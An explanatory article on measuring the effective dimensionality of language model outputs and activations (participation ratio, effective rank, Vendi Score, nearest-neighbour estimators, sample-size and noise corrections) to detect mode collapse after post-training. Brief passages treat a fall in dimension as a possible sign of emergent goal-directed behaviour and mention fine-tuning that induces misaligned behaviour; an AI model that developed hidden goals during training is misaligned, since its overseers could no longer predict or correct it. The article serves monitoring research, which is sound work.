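# Effective dimensionality of language model behavior as a sign of changed capability or alignment

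## What effective dimensionality measures and why a fall might matter

Effective dimensionality is the number of independent ways a set of data varies. Researchers compute it for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using the text the model writes or the numbers inside the network as it runs. It often falls during training. A fall may mean that the model has settled on one answer where it used to give several, or that it has lost abilities. A more speculative explanation is that the model has begun to pursue a goal.

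Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) recorded a large fall of this kind in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled sixteen answers to each of a set of story-writing prompts from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A language model chooses each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random, so the same prompt can produce sixteen different stories. The earliest version's sixteen answers amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories by the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of dissimilar items in a set, compared with about 2.6 for the fully trained versions.

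Other models do this too. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, using requests as plain as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5%.

Nobody who read just one of these stories would notice a problem. When Karouzos and colleagues had another language model judge the Olmo stories in pairs, it picked the trained versions' stories over the earliest version's more than 97% of the time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the general point that a test that grades outputs one at a time cannot detect lost variety, because each near-identical output deserves its good grade. The usual training curves do not help much either. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss, the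 prediction error that training reduces, went down steadily while the dimension of the network's internal states fell, rose and fell again. A measure of dimension also needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for monitoring a long training run when it isn't known in advance what might go wrong.

### Directions of variation

Suppose someone measures the height and arm span of a thousand adults and plots each person as a point. Tall people tend to have long arms, so the points form a thin cloud along a slanted line. A point's position along that line is nearly enough to determine both of its coordinates. The line is one direction of variation, and the short axis across the cloud is another, much less important one. If nine tenths of the variance (the average squared distance from the center) lies along the cloud and one tenth across it, the common measures of effective dimensionality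 give values between 1.2 and 1.4, compared with 2 for a perfectly round cloud.

An effective number of three means that the data are as varied as three equally common items, or three equally important directions, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Real shares are rarely equal, so quite different sets can have the same score. The team asked fifteen models for metaphors about time. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over many less common alternatives. The effective number of comparisons was 1.86, close to the score of 2 that two equally common metaphors would have given.

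The measures computed from directions also do not depend on size. Shrinking a cloud of points to a hundredth of its width in every direction does not change its effective dimensionality, so a repetitive model can still have high effective dimensionality. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time was the least varied when judged by how close together a single model's answers lay, but the most varied by participation ratio, a measure that the largest directions dominate. The answers clustered tightly around the image of a river, and their small remaining differences pointed in many directions.

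The same picture applies inside a network, with more axes. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one below. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation. In current models this list has thousands of entries, so one activation is a point in a space with thousands of axes. Neuroscientists treat the brain's response to a stimulus in the same way, with one axis per neuron (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*). Li and colleagues run many texts through a model and keep the last layer's activation at the final token of each, because the model computes its next word from that activation, which can draw on the whole preceding text.

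A covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of points, even in thousands of dimensions. It has a row and a column for every axis, and each entry records how strongly two axes vary together. From the matrix we can calculate the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on, for as many directions as there are axes. The variance along each of these directions is an eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest form the eigenspectrum. The height and arm-span cloud has two eigenvalues, in a ratio of nine to one. If the eigenvalues drop steeply, the data vary mostly along a few directions.

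Schaeffer and colleagues credit the participation ratio to the physicists Bell and Dean, who studied how far the vibrations of atoms in glass extend through space in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* (1970). *Structural, mechanical, and vibrational properties of particulate physical gels* (2021) defines the ratio in physics as a count of the particles that take part in a vibration, which is all of them if they move equally and one if a single particle moves alone. Neuroscientists count directions of brain activity instead of particles. A hundred neurons that fire independently and vary equally have a ratio of one hundred, and the ratio drops as their firing becomes correlated.

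In data analysis, Robert Bennett coined the term "intrinsic dimension" in 1965 for a different notion, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a data set. Later methods estimate it from the distances between neighboring points, so a wire bent through many directions still counts as one-dimensional. Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in 2007. It is similar to the participation ratio but gives more weight to directions with little variance. In 2023 Garrido and colleagues used it under the name RankMe for self-supervised learning, where networks learn from unlabeled data and a quality measure that needs no labels is especially useful.

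### The stages of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a collection of text, about six trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document in almost any voice but does not reliably answer questions.

Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the prediction exercise on example answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the second model. Reinforcement learning with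 verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct final answer in mathematics or code that passes its tests. Developers can use any of these methods for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful answers.

Developers usually apply several post-training stages in sequence. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions, DPO on about 200,000 pairs and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. Comparing only the base model with the finished model does not show which stage reduced the variety. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticizes earlier work on fiction for this limitation, and follows a single line of models through four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR.

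One measure of ability will matter throughout. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw a larger number of answers N, count the correct ones c, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers from the N contains only wrong ones. They then average over problems. The value of k changes what the score says about a model. Take one model that solves every problem half the time, and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With sixteen attempts the first model gets nearly everything right and the second is still at 50%. A high pass@1 shows reliability, and a high pass@k at large k shows how much lies within a model's reach. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems,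 Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model was right 56% of the time on its first attempt and the reasoning version 93%, yet within sixteen attempts every version solved between 94% and 97%.

### Outputs, activations and weight changes

Outputs, activations and weight changes all have a dimension, so a claim that a model's "dimension fell" is incomplete unless it specifies which was measured. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines separate measures for each.

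Behavior includes only a model's outputs, and researchers usually turn that text into points with an embedding model, a network that places passages with similar meanings close together. They must also choose which kind of variety to measure. On the story prompts, Olmo 3's wording became more varied after training while the meanings converged, so a count of distinct phrases would have shown more variety. Researchers can also score conduct directly instead of embedding text. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), each point is one model fine-tuned on one data set, and its coordinates are the shifts in eight behaviors. After each data set's average was subtracted, the participation ratio across 104 such points was only 1.63 out of a possible eight.

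Activations give indirect evidence of behavior. Researchers can feed the same texts to every checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues do with 12,000 texts, so the dimension can't change just because the model has begun to write about different things. But an activation's effect on the output depends on the later layers, and a direction with low variance may change the output a lot while one with high variance barely changes it. Li and colleagues deleted the ten largest directions, the ones that dominate a participation ratio, from the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

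Weight changes are even further removed from behavior. The difference between a layer's new and old weights is a matrix, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in which training altered the layer. Often an engineer has fixed the maximum beforehand. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with limited computing resources, add a small trainable component that can change a weight matrix along only a few directions, sixteen in the default setup of Liu and colleagues. In that case, a low count reflects the method and reveals little about what the model learned. It also doesn't limit the effect on behavior, because every token passes through the altered matrix and a change along one direction can affect every answer.

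### Three readings of a fall

Mode collapse is the mildest explanation for a fall in the variety of outputs. Repeated samples for the same prompt become nearly identical although other good answers exist. Reinforcement learning can be expected to cause this because an objective that only maximizes average reward does not penalize dropping one of two answers that earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this objective is enough to produce collapse even with careful tuning.

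If mode collapse is the only change, the missing answers should still be available. A user who rewords the request or asks for something unusual should get them back, and answers to different prompts should differ from one another as much as before. Schaeffer and colleagues use an example from ecology that shows how a pooled measurement could easily miss the change. Two forests contain the same fifty species, but every plot in the first has all fifty, while each plot in the second has only one, and neighboring plots differ. A census of the whole forest would give the same result for both. They use the example to separate variety within a model from variety between models, but it applies equally well to prompts. Mode collapse turns the first kind of forest into the second, so a test for it should measure variety within each prompt.

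Narrowing is a more serious loss, in which the model can no longer produce certain solutions or viewpoints, even on request. Rewording the prompt should not help, and drawing more samples should help little. On checkable problems, pass@k at large k should drop below the base model's, since the model can no longer solve some problems that the base model occasionally solved. Refusals are hard to classify. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may have lost the knowledge or learned to withhold it, and its ordinary output looks the same either way.

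The third reading is that a fall might mean the system has become more goal-directed. A system is goal-directed to the degree that one can predict its behavior by assuming that it pursues some outcome and adapts its actions to reach it. Such a system should reach similar end states from many starting points, so its outcomes should vary less than those of a system with no aim. The AI company Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science Blog that language models are by nature dynamical systems, which trace paths through a high-dimensional space, and that making such a system act as a coherent optimizer takes a great many constraints, often a number that grows exponentially with the dimension. If training did impose those constraints, one might expect fewer free directions afterwards, which gives this reading some theoretical support. But the same argument suggests that coherent goals are hard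 to produce, which should lower the prior probability of this reading whenever a more mundane one is available.

Mode collapse may be connected to goals. A base model resembles a mixture of speakers with different aims, and human ratings may favor a few of those speakers, so fewer aims remain after training. This plausibly explains why trained models sound alike. It is a much weaker explanation for why a model keeps answering 97 when asked for a random number. There, training seems to have made an already likely token more likely, with no aim involved.

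If a fall in effective dimensionality reflects a goal, the model should find another way to the same outcome when its usual route is blocked. The other explanations don't predict this. A model that has collapsed onto one answer, for example, should repeat it and fail. Effective dimensionality can't distinguish these two cases if it is measured only on behavior without such obstacles.

Activations can lose dimensions because a network has learned a simpler and correct description of its world. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained small networks to predict what an agent would observe after a move. When the moves could be long, the participation ratio of the activations dropped sharply, because the networks had learned that the positions in their artificial world lay along a line. The networks had no goal and had lost no ability.

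## How to compute an effective dimension

### From texts to shares of variance

To track the dimension of a model's activations through training, a researcher first picks a set of texts, a layer and a token position. Li and colleagues used passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and took the activations from the last layer at the final token. They found the same rises and falls at intermediate layers, which suggests that the last layer is enough to track the overall trend.

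*Less is More* (2025), a study of how training reshapes activations, uses activations from all token positions instead. The team ran 7,000 text sequences through a model, removed duplicate activations and randomly sampled 60,000 of the rest. Such a sample includes variation among the words within a single text, so its dimension isn't comparable with one computed from final tokens.

The result can depend heavily on which texts are used. The same team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on a collection of dialogues between people. On dialogues from that collection that were left out of training, the average dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Wikipedia articles and Reddit comments, it changed by at most 0.1.

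The activations go into a matrix $F$ with a row for each of the $M$ points and a column for each of the $d$ axes. Subtracting each column's mean moves the center of the cloud to zero. Without this step, the offset of the whole cloud from zero would count as a direction of variation, often the largest one. The covariance matrix is then

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M} F^{\top} F .$$

Dividing each of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ by their total gives the shares of variance

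$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} .$$

The height and arm-span cloud has shares of 0.9 and 0.1. $M$ centered points span at most $M-1$ directions, so sixteen answers can't have a dimension above fifteen. Estimates from small samples tend to be too low even when they are well below that limit.

Some researchers also divide each column by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, recommends this when the columns have arbitrary or incompatible units, because otherwise the column with the largest numbers dominates. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) standardizes its data this way to compare 12,442 people's numeric answers to fifteen survey questions with the answers Gemini and GPT-5-mini gave in the role of those people. Standardizing removed the difference in total variance between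 the humans and the models, leaving only how the answers vary together.

### Fixed text or the model's own text

Researchers can give every checkpoint the same texts or let each checkpoint generate its own. With fixed texts, any change in the activations must come from the weights. *Less is More* compared the activations of the base and fine-tuned models token by token, which was possible because both models split text into the same tokens. But fixed texts may be unlike anything the model now writes. A model could start writing the same story for every prompt while its activations on web pages stay as varied as before.

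To measure behavior from generated text, Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per prompt, with the same settings for every checkpoint. They deleted the reasoning that some checkpoints write before answering, so their scores describe only the final answers. If the score falls, the answers have become more alike.

When a base model and a trained model each generate their own text, a drop in the dimension of the activations is harder to interpret, because both the weights and the text have changed. One way to separate these effects is to save both models' answers and run each set through both models. If both models' activations have a lower dimension on the trained model's answers than on the base model's, the text accounts for at least part of the drop. If the trained model's activations have a lower dimension than the base model's on each set, the weights account for at least part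 of it.

With several answers to each of several prompts, there is also a choice between pooling everything and treating each prompt separately. Schaeffer and colleagues give the relevant identity for answers from several models, and it holds equally for prompts that have the same number of answers each:

$$\Sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \overline{\Sigma}_{\text{within}} + \Sigma_{\text{between}} .$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance within a group, and the second is the covariance of the group averages. The total variance is therefore the sum of the variances within and between groups, but effective dimensions don't add this way. With a plain request for a metaphor, the participation ratio averaged 9.3 within a single model, 4.6 among the models' average answers and 13.8 for all answers pooled. Rewording the request to give the models a poet's persona raised these figures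 to 19.2, 5.8 and 44.8. The pooled figure doesn't determine the within-model one, so a test for mode collapse has to compute the dimension for each prompt separately and then average.

### Summaries of the spectrum

The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} .$$

If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $n$, the same as the rank of the covariance matrix. Chun and colleagues describe it as a softer version of rank, because shrinking one of the $n$ eigenvalues gives a ratio between $n-1$ and $n$. For example, eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.5 give 2.78. The ratio also takes little computation, because it can be found without calculating the eigenvalues. The numerator is the square of the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of all its entries.

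Effective rank uses the entropy of the shares:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right) .$$

Entropy is largest when all the shares are equal and zero when one direction has all the variance. Taking the exponential turns it into a count of directions. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* justifies this with an older result by L. L. Campbell. Suppose random vectors have variances proportional to the shares along $d$ directions. Multiplying components of $R$ independent vectors, one from each, gives a quantity with $d^R$ coefficients. When $R$ is large, about $\text{ER}^R$ of these coefficients are enough to approximate it, which works out to ER coefficients per vector.

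Del Giudice calculated an effective rank of 17.47 for scores on 30 personality traits from 617,180 people in the United States. The effective rank is well below 30 because many of the traits are correlated.

Another summary describes how fast the eigenvalues shrink. Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of language model activations roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha} ,$$

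which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ when both axes of the plot are logarithmic. A larger exponent means a steeper drop and a lower dimension. In a space with 4,096 axes, an exact power law with an exponent of 1 has a participation ratio of about 48 and an effective rank of about 430. With an exponent of 2, these fall to 2.5 and 5.1.

The exponent doesn't depend on the width of the network. If it stays at 1 but the number of axes is cut to 1,024, the participation ratio falls to 34 and the effective rank to about 180. The exponent is therefore better for comparing models of different sizes, provided that the eigenvalues lie near a straight line.

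The last summary is the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance, counting from the largest. It is easy to explain, but the threshold is arbitrary. For the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, reaching 90% took between 60 and 110 components, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and reaching 95% took between 113 and 189. Both ranges are far above the pooled participation ratio of 13.8, so a reader given a dimension of 80 needs to know which measure produced it.

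### One family, opposite answers

The participation ratio and effective rank belong to the same family, as Del Giudice explains. The Rényi entropy of order $q$ is

$$H_q = \frac{1}{1-q} \ln \sum_i p_i^q ,$$

and its exponential is an effective number of directions. Setting $q = 2$ gives $H_2 = -\ln \sum_i p_i^2$, whose exponential is the participation ratio. At $q = 1$ the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because the shares sum to one. Its limit comes from differentiating the top and bottom with respect to $q$. The logarithm's derivative at $q = 1$ is $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ and the derivative of $1-q$ is $-1$, so

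$$H_1 = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

whose exponential is effective rank. Ecologists have long used this family to count the effective number of species in a habitat.

A higher order gives more weight to large shares. Order 0 counts every nonzero share equally, which gives the ordinary rank, and at infinite order only the largest share matters. The participation ratio can never exceed effective rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Averaging the shares with the shares themselves as weights gives

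$$\ln \sum_i p_i \, p_i \;\geq\; \sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Reversing the signs turns this into $H_2 \leq H_1$. The two measures are equal when all the nonzero shares are.

Although these measures are closely related, one can rise while another falls. Suppose that two directions each start with a 0.5 share of the variance. After some training, one direction has a share of 0.75 and another twenty-five have 0.01 each. The sum of squares is $0.5625 + 0.0025 = 0.565$, so the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.77. The entropy is $0.216 + 1.151 = 1.367$, so effective rank rises from 2 to 3.92.

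| Measure | Shares 0.5 and 0.5 | Share 0.75 and twenty-five shares of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (order 0) | 2 | 26 |
| Effective rank (order 1) | 2 | 3.92 |
| Participation ratio (order 2) | 2 | 1.77 |
| Inverse of the largest share (infinite order) | 2 | 1.33 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 2 | 16 |

In this run, the participation ratio falls while the effective rank nearly doubles. Both measurements are correct. The largest direction has become more dominant while the remaining variance has spread over many more directions, and no single number can describe that change.

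The choice of measure depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the dimension would be worse. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates how many independent abilities a collection of AI tests measures. It uses the participation ratio because an overestimate would make the collection seem broader than it is. Del Giudice recommends effective rank for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious lower estimate. Neither measure separates meaningful variation from noise, and adding noise usually raises both.

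Li and colleagues' deletion experiment is a good reason not to rely on the participation ratio alone for language models. Reporting both measures takes little extra work, and a plot of the eigenspectrum shows the reason for any disagreement between them.

### Different quantities called effective rank

Papers use the name "effective rank" for different calculations. Some of the differences come from whether the calculation uses covariance eigenvalues or singular values, which play roughly the same role for a general matrix. The covariance eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the centered activation matrix $F$, divided by $M$. Roy and Vetterli define effective rank from the unsquared singular values of any given matrix, so the result depends on whether that matrix holds the activations or their covariances.

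If an activation matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, using them directly gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.75. Squaring them first gives 9 and 1, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the height and arm-span cloud, and the effective rank is 1.38.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses the unsquared singular values of the embedding matrix. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe but compute it from covariance eigenvalues, so the two papers' scores are on different scales. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) applies the unsquared version to the weight matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then divides the result by the largest possible value, so its effective rank lies between 0 and 1. *Differential Functionalism*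 (2026), a paper about conscious experience, calls the participation ratio "effective rank".

The participation ratio also depends on whether the singular values are squared. For singular values of 3 and 1, the ratio is 1.6 without squaring and 1.22 with squaring. Ratzon and Barak use unsquared singular values when they analyze the matrix that best predicts an agent's next observation in their simplest task.

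Squaring the singular values can even determine whether the effective dimension rises or falls. In the example with twenty-five small shares, the participation ratio fell from 2 to 1.77. The square roots of those shares are 0.87 for the large direction and 0.1 for each small one, and the participation ratio computed from these square roots rises from 2 to 11.3. A paper that reports a fall should state which matrix it used, whether it centered the data and whether it squared the singular values, because another team could make different choices and report a rise from the same activations.

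### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, applies the effective-rank formula to a set of outputs. It starts from a matrix $K$ whose entries are the similarities between every pair of $n$ outputs, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. Dividing $K$ by $n$ makes its eigenvalues $\mu_i$ sum to one, and the score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \mu_i \ln \mu_i\right) .$$

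Suppose that a model gives four answers, of which the first two are identical and the last two are identical, while answers from different pairs have nothing in common. Then

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the score is 2. Four identical answers would score 1 and four completely dissimilar ones would score 4.

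For real text, Karouzos and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The embeddings of two answers to the same prompt are rarely at right angles, even when the answers express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model sort answers by the idea they expressed. With an OpenAI embedding model, the median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Replacing the zeros in the matrix above with 0.70 changes the eigenvalues to 0.85 and 0.15 and lowers the score from 2 to 1.53, although there are still two ideas. With 0.11, the score would be 1.99.

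The Vendi Score therefore depends on the embedding model as well as the answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to an embedding model from Google, the average similarity among a single model's metaphors rose from 0.805 to 0.831 for the same text. Their main comparisons between prompt wordings held with both embedding models. It is reasonable to trust a fall in the score that appears with two unrelated embedding models, but a given score doesn't correspond to a fixed number of ideas.

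Unlike the spectral measures, the usual cosine version of the Vendi Score doesn't center the data, so whatever the answers have in common counts as one large direction. Suppose sixteen answers are near-copies with small, unrelated differences, and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. One eigenvalue of $K/16$ is 0.906 and the other fifteen are 0.00625 each, which gives a Vendi Score of 1.76. Centering removes the large eigenvalue and leaves fifteen equal ones, so the effective rank and participation ratio of the centered embeddings are both 15. The Vendi Score is therefore more useful for detecting the repetitive answers of mode collapse, since the centered measures describe how the small differences are arranged, as they did for the metaphors about time.

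### Dimension from neighboring points

All the measures so far depend on straight directions. Intrinsic dimension requires a different calculation, usually based on how quickly neighbors accumulate around a point. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by four, and in $D$ dimensions by $2^D$. The formal version of this idea is the pointwise dimension,

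$$D(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln P(x, r)}{\ln r} ,$$

where $P(x, r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. If that probability is proportional to $r^D$, the limit is $D$.

With a finite sample, the radius can't shrink to zero, so the estimators use the distances to the nearest neighbors. Let $T_i$ be the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbor, and assume that the points are equally dense out to the $k$-th. The $k-1$ closer neighbors are then distributed uniformly at random in a ball of radius $T_k$. The chance that any one of them lies within distance $r$ of $x$ is the fraction of the ball's volume inside that radius, $(r/T_k)^D$.

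Now take the logarithm of the ratio between $T_k$ and the distance $T$ to one of these neighbors. It exceeds $t$ when $T$ is less than $T_k e^{-t}$, so

$$P\left(\ln \frac{T_k}{T} > t\right) = e^{-Dt} .$$

This is an exponential distribution with mean $1/D$. The value of $D$ that makes the observed distances most likely is one divided by the average log ratio:

$$\hat{D}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1} .$$

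*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives this maximum likelihood estimator, which goes back to Levina and Bickel. It uses only ratios, so rescaling the data does not change the estimate.

TwoNN is the special case $k = 2$. It uses only the ratio of the second neighbor's distance to the first's, which exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-D}$. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. At a hundred dimensions, the two nearest neighbors are almost equally far away, so the estimate depends on tiny differences. A single ratio is very noisy, so researchers combine many points, for example by averaging the log ratios and taking the reciprocal of the average. *Less is More* runs TwoNN separately on the 128 nearest neighbors of each sampled token and averages the results, because the dimension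 varies a lot between regions.

Gride compares more distant neighbors, such as the fourth with the second or the sixty-fourth with the thirty-second. A ball that holds twice as many points has about twice the volume, so the typical ratio of the two radii is about $2^{1/D}$. More exactly, if the neighbors have ranks $a$ and $b$, the smaller ball's share of the larger one's volume is

$$\left(\frac{T_a}{T_b}\right)^D ,$$

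and this follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for fractions, with parameters $a$ and $b-a$. Researchers choose the $D$ that best fits the observed ratios. Wider neighborhoods reduce the noise, but the assumption of equal density then has to hold over a larger region. Schulte and Rügamer average six such ratios, from second against first up to sixty-fourth against thirty-second. They also show that estimates of this kind can fail to follow the true dimension of a network's activations.

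A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, shows how much intrinsic and effective dimension can differ. If a wire winds ten times around a cylinder of radius 1 and height 2.45, with a thousand points spread evenly along it, the distance along the wire is enough to specify any point, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But the points vary about equally along all three spatial axes, so their participation ratio is 2.99. Projecting them onto any plane would lose about a third of the variance.

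The nearest-neighbor estimate of the helix's dimension depends on the scale. Points are about 0.06 apart along the wire and neighboring turns are about 0.25 apart, so a point's two nearest neighbors almost always lie on its own turn, and TwoNN gives a value near one. A ball around the point that reaches its sixty-fourth neighbor includes several turns. At that scale the coils resemble the surface of a cylinder, and Gride's estimate moves toward two.

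Effective dimension can also be smaller than intrinsic dimension. The height and arm-span cloud has an intrinsic dimension of two, because neither measurement exactly determines the other, but its participation ratio is only 1.22. A training run that straightened the helix into a line would lower the participation ratio from about three to one without changing the intrinsic dimension. A run that squeezed a round cloud into an ellipse would also lower the participation ratio and leave the intrinsic dimension at two.

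## Changes that come from the measurement and not the model

A measured dimension can fall between two checkpoints even if the true dimension did not, because the researcher used fewer texts for the second one, formatted the prompts differently or included one extreme activation. Checking for such errors usually takes much less work than searching for a cause in the model.

### Too few samples

Suppose that a model's activations vary equally, with a variance of 1, along $d$ directions, and that a researcher estimates the participation ratio from $n$ texts. The numerator is the square of the total variance, about $d^2$. The denominator is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals an average over all pairs of centered activations:

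$$\sum_k \lambda_k^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2 .$$

For two different texts, the squared dot product averages $d$. But the sum also pairs each text with itself. The dot product is then the squared length of the activation, about $d$, and its square is about $d^2$. One pair in every $n$ is of this kind, which adds about $d^2/n$ to the average. The measured ratio is therefore

$$\text{PR}_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{d^2}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{nd}{n+d} .$$

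| True dimension | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 | 909 |
| 500 | 83 | 333 | 476 |
| 50 | 33 | 48 | 50 |

With 1,000 true dimensions, cutting the sample from 1,000 texts to 100 lowers the measured dimensionality from 500 to 91, even though the model hasn't changed. The sample could shrink by accident if a researcher discards duplicates or refusals before the calculation and a later checkpoint produces more of them. Small samples can also make a real change look much smaller. With 100 texts, a fall from 1,000 true dimensions to 500 appears as a fall from 91 to 83.

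Real eigenvalues aren't equal, but Chun and colleagues derive a similar rule for the general case:

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}} ,$$

where $Q$ is the number of recorded neurons. The rule assumes that all three numbers are large and that the activations have similar lengths. The $Q$ term matters for brain recordings, which reach only some of the neurons. In a language model every neuron is available, so only the number of texts needs correcting.

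Their correction leaves out the products that use the same text twice. In the example above, the remaining pairs average $d$, and the ratio becomes $d^2/d = d$. Subtracting the mean also reuses texts, so the full estimator averages products of up to four different texts. A small bias remains because dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not give an unbiased result.

On artificial data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Another test used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The dimension was computed from the final token's activation, which has 4,096 entries, and recomputed on random subsets of the sentences. The uncorrected estimate depended heavily on subset size, while the corrected one barely changed.

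With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low at every layer, but it still rose toward the middle of the network and then fell, as it should. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, likewise found that the ranking of eight open models by participation ratio or effective rank was broadly stable across sample sizes. The uncorrected measure may therefore be enough to show which of two checkpoints has the higher dimension when both are measured on samples of the same size, but not how large the difference is.

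Recomputing the dimension from a random half of the texts is a simple way to check whether the sample is large enough. If the true dimension is 1,000, going from 1,000 texts to 500 lowers the measured value from 500 to 333, a clear sign that the sample is too small. If the value hardly changes, sample size is unlikely to be the problem.

### Noise

Noise usually raises the measured dimensionality. If ten directions each have a variance of 1, and random noise adds 0.01 to the variance along each of 1,000 axes, the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 39. The noise along any one axis is tiny, but across all 1,000 axes it doubles the total variance.

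A network that reads the same text twice computes practically the same activations, so noise is mainly a problem for generated text. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model's answers differ between prompts, and averages $k$ sampled answers to each prompt. The covariance of these averages is

$$\Sigma_{\text{between}} + \frac{1}{k} \Sigma_{\text{within}} ,$$

where the second term is left over from the randomness of individual answers. If training makes the answers to each prompt more alike, this term shrinks. The measured dimension between prompts can then fall even though the typical answers to different prompts are as different as before. Mode collapse would look like a loss of variety across prompts.

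Split-half covariance removes the extra term. The researcher randomly divides each prompt's answers into two halves and averages each half, which gives two matrices $A$ and $B$ with a row for every prompt. After centering both, the researcher computes

$$C = \frac{1}{n} A^{\top} B, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)} ,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The random parts of the two halves are unrelated, so their products average to zero. The part that depends on the prompt is the same in both halves and remains. If this ratio is far below the ordinary one, noise was inflating the count.

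Chun and colleagues include a similar correction in their estimator, which takes the factors of each product from two repetitions of the experiment. Two repetitions are enough if the noise averages to zero and is independent between them. The number of prompts still matters, so a study with few prompts needs both corrections.

This correction is appropriate only for comparing prompts. A researcher testing whether a model's answers to a single prompt have become alike wants to measure the randomness.

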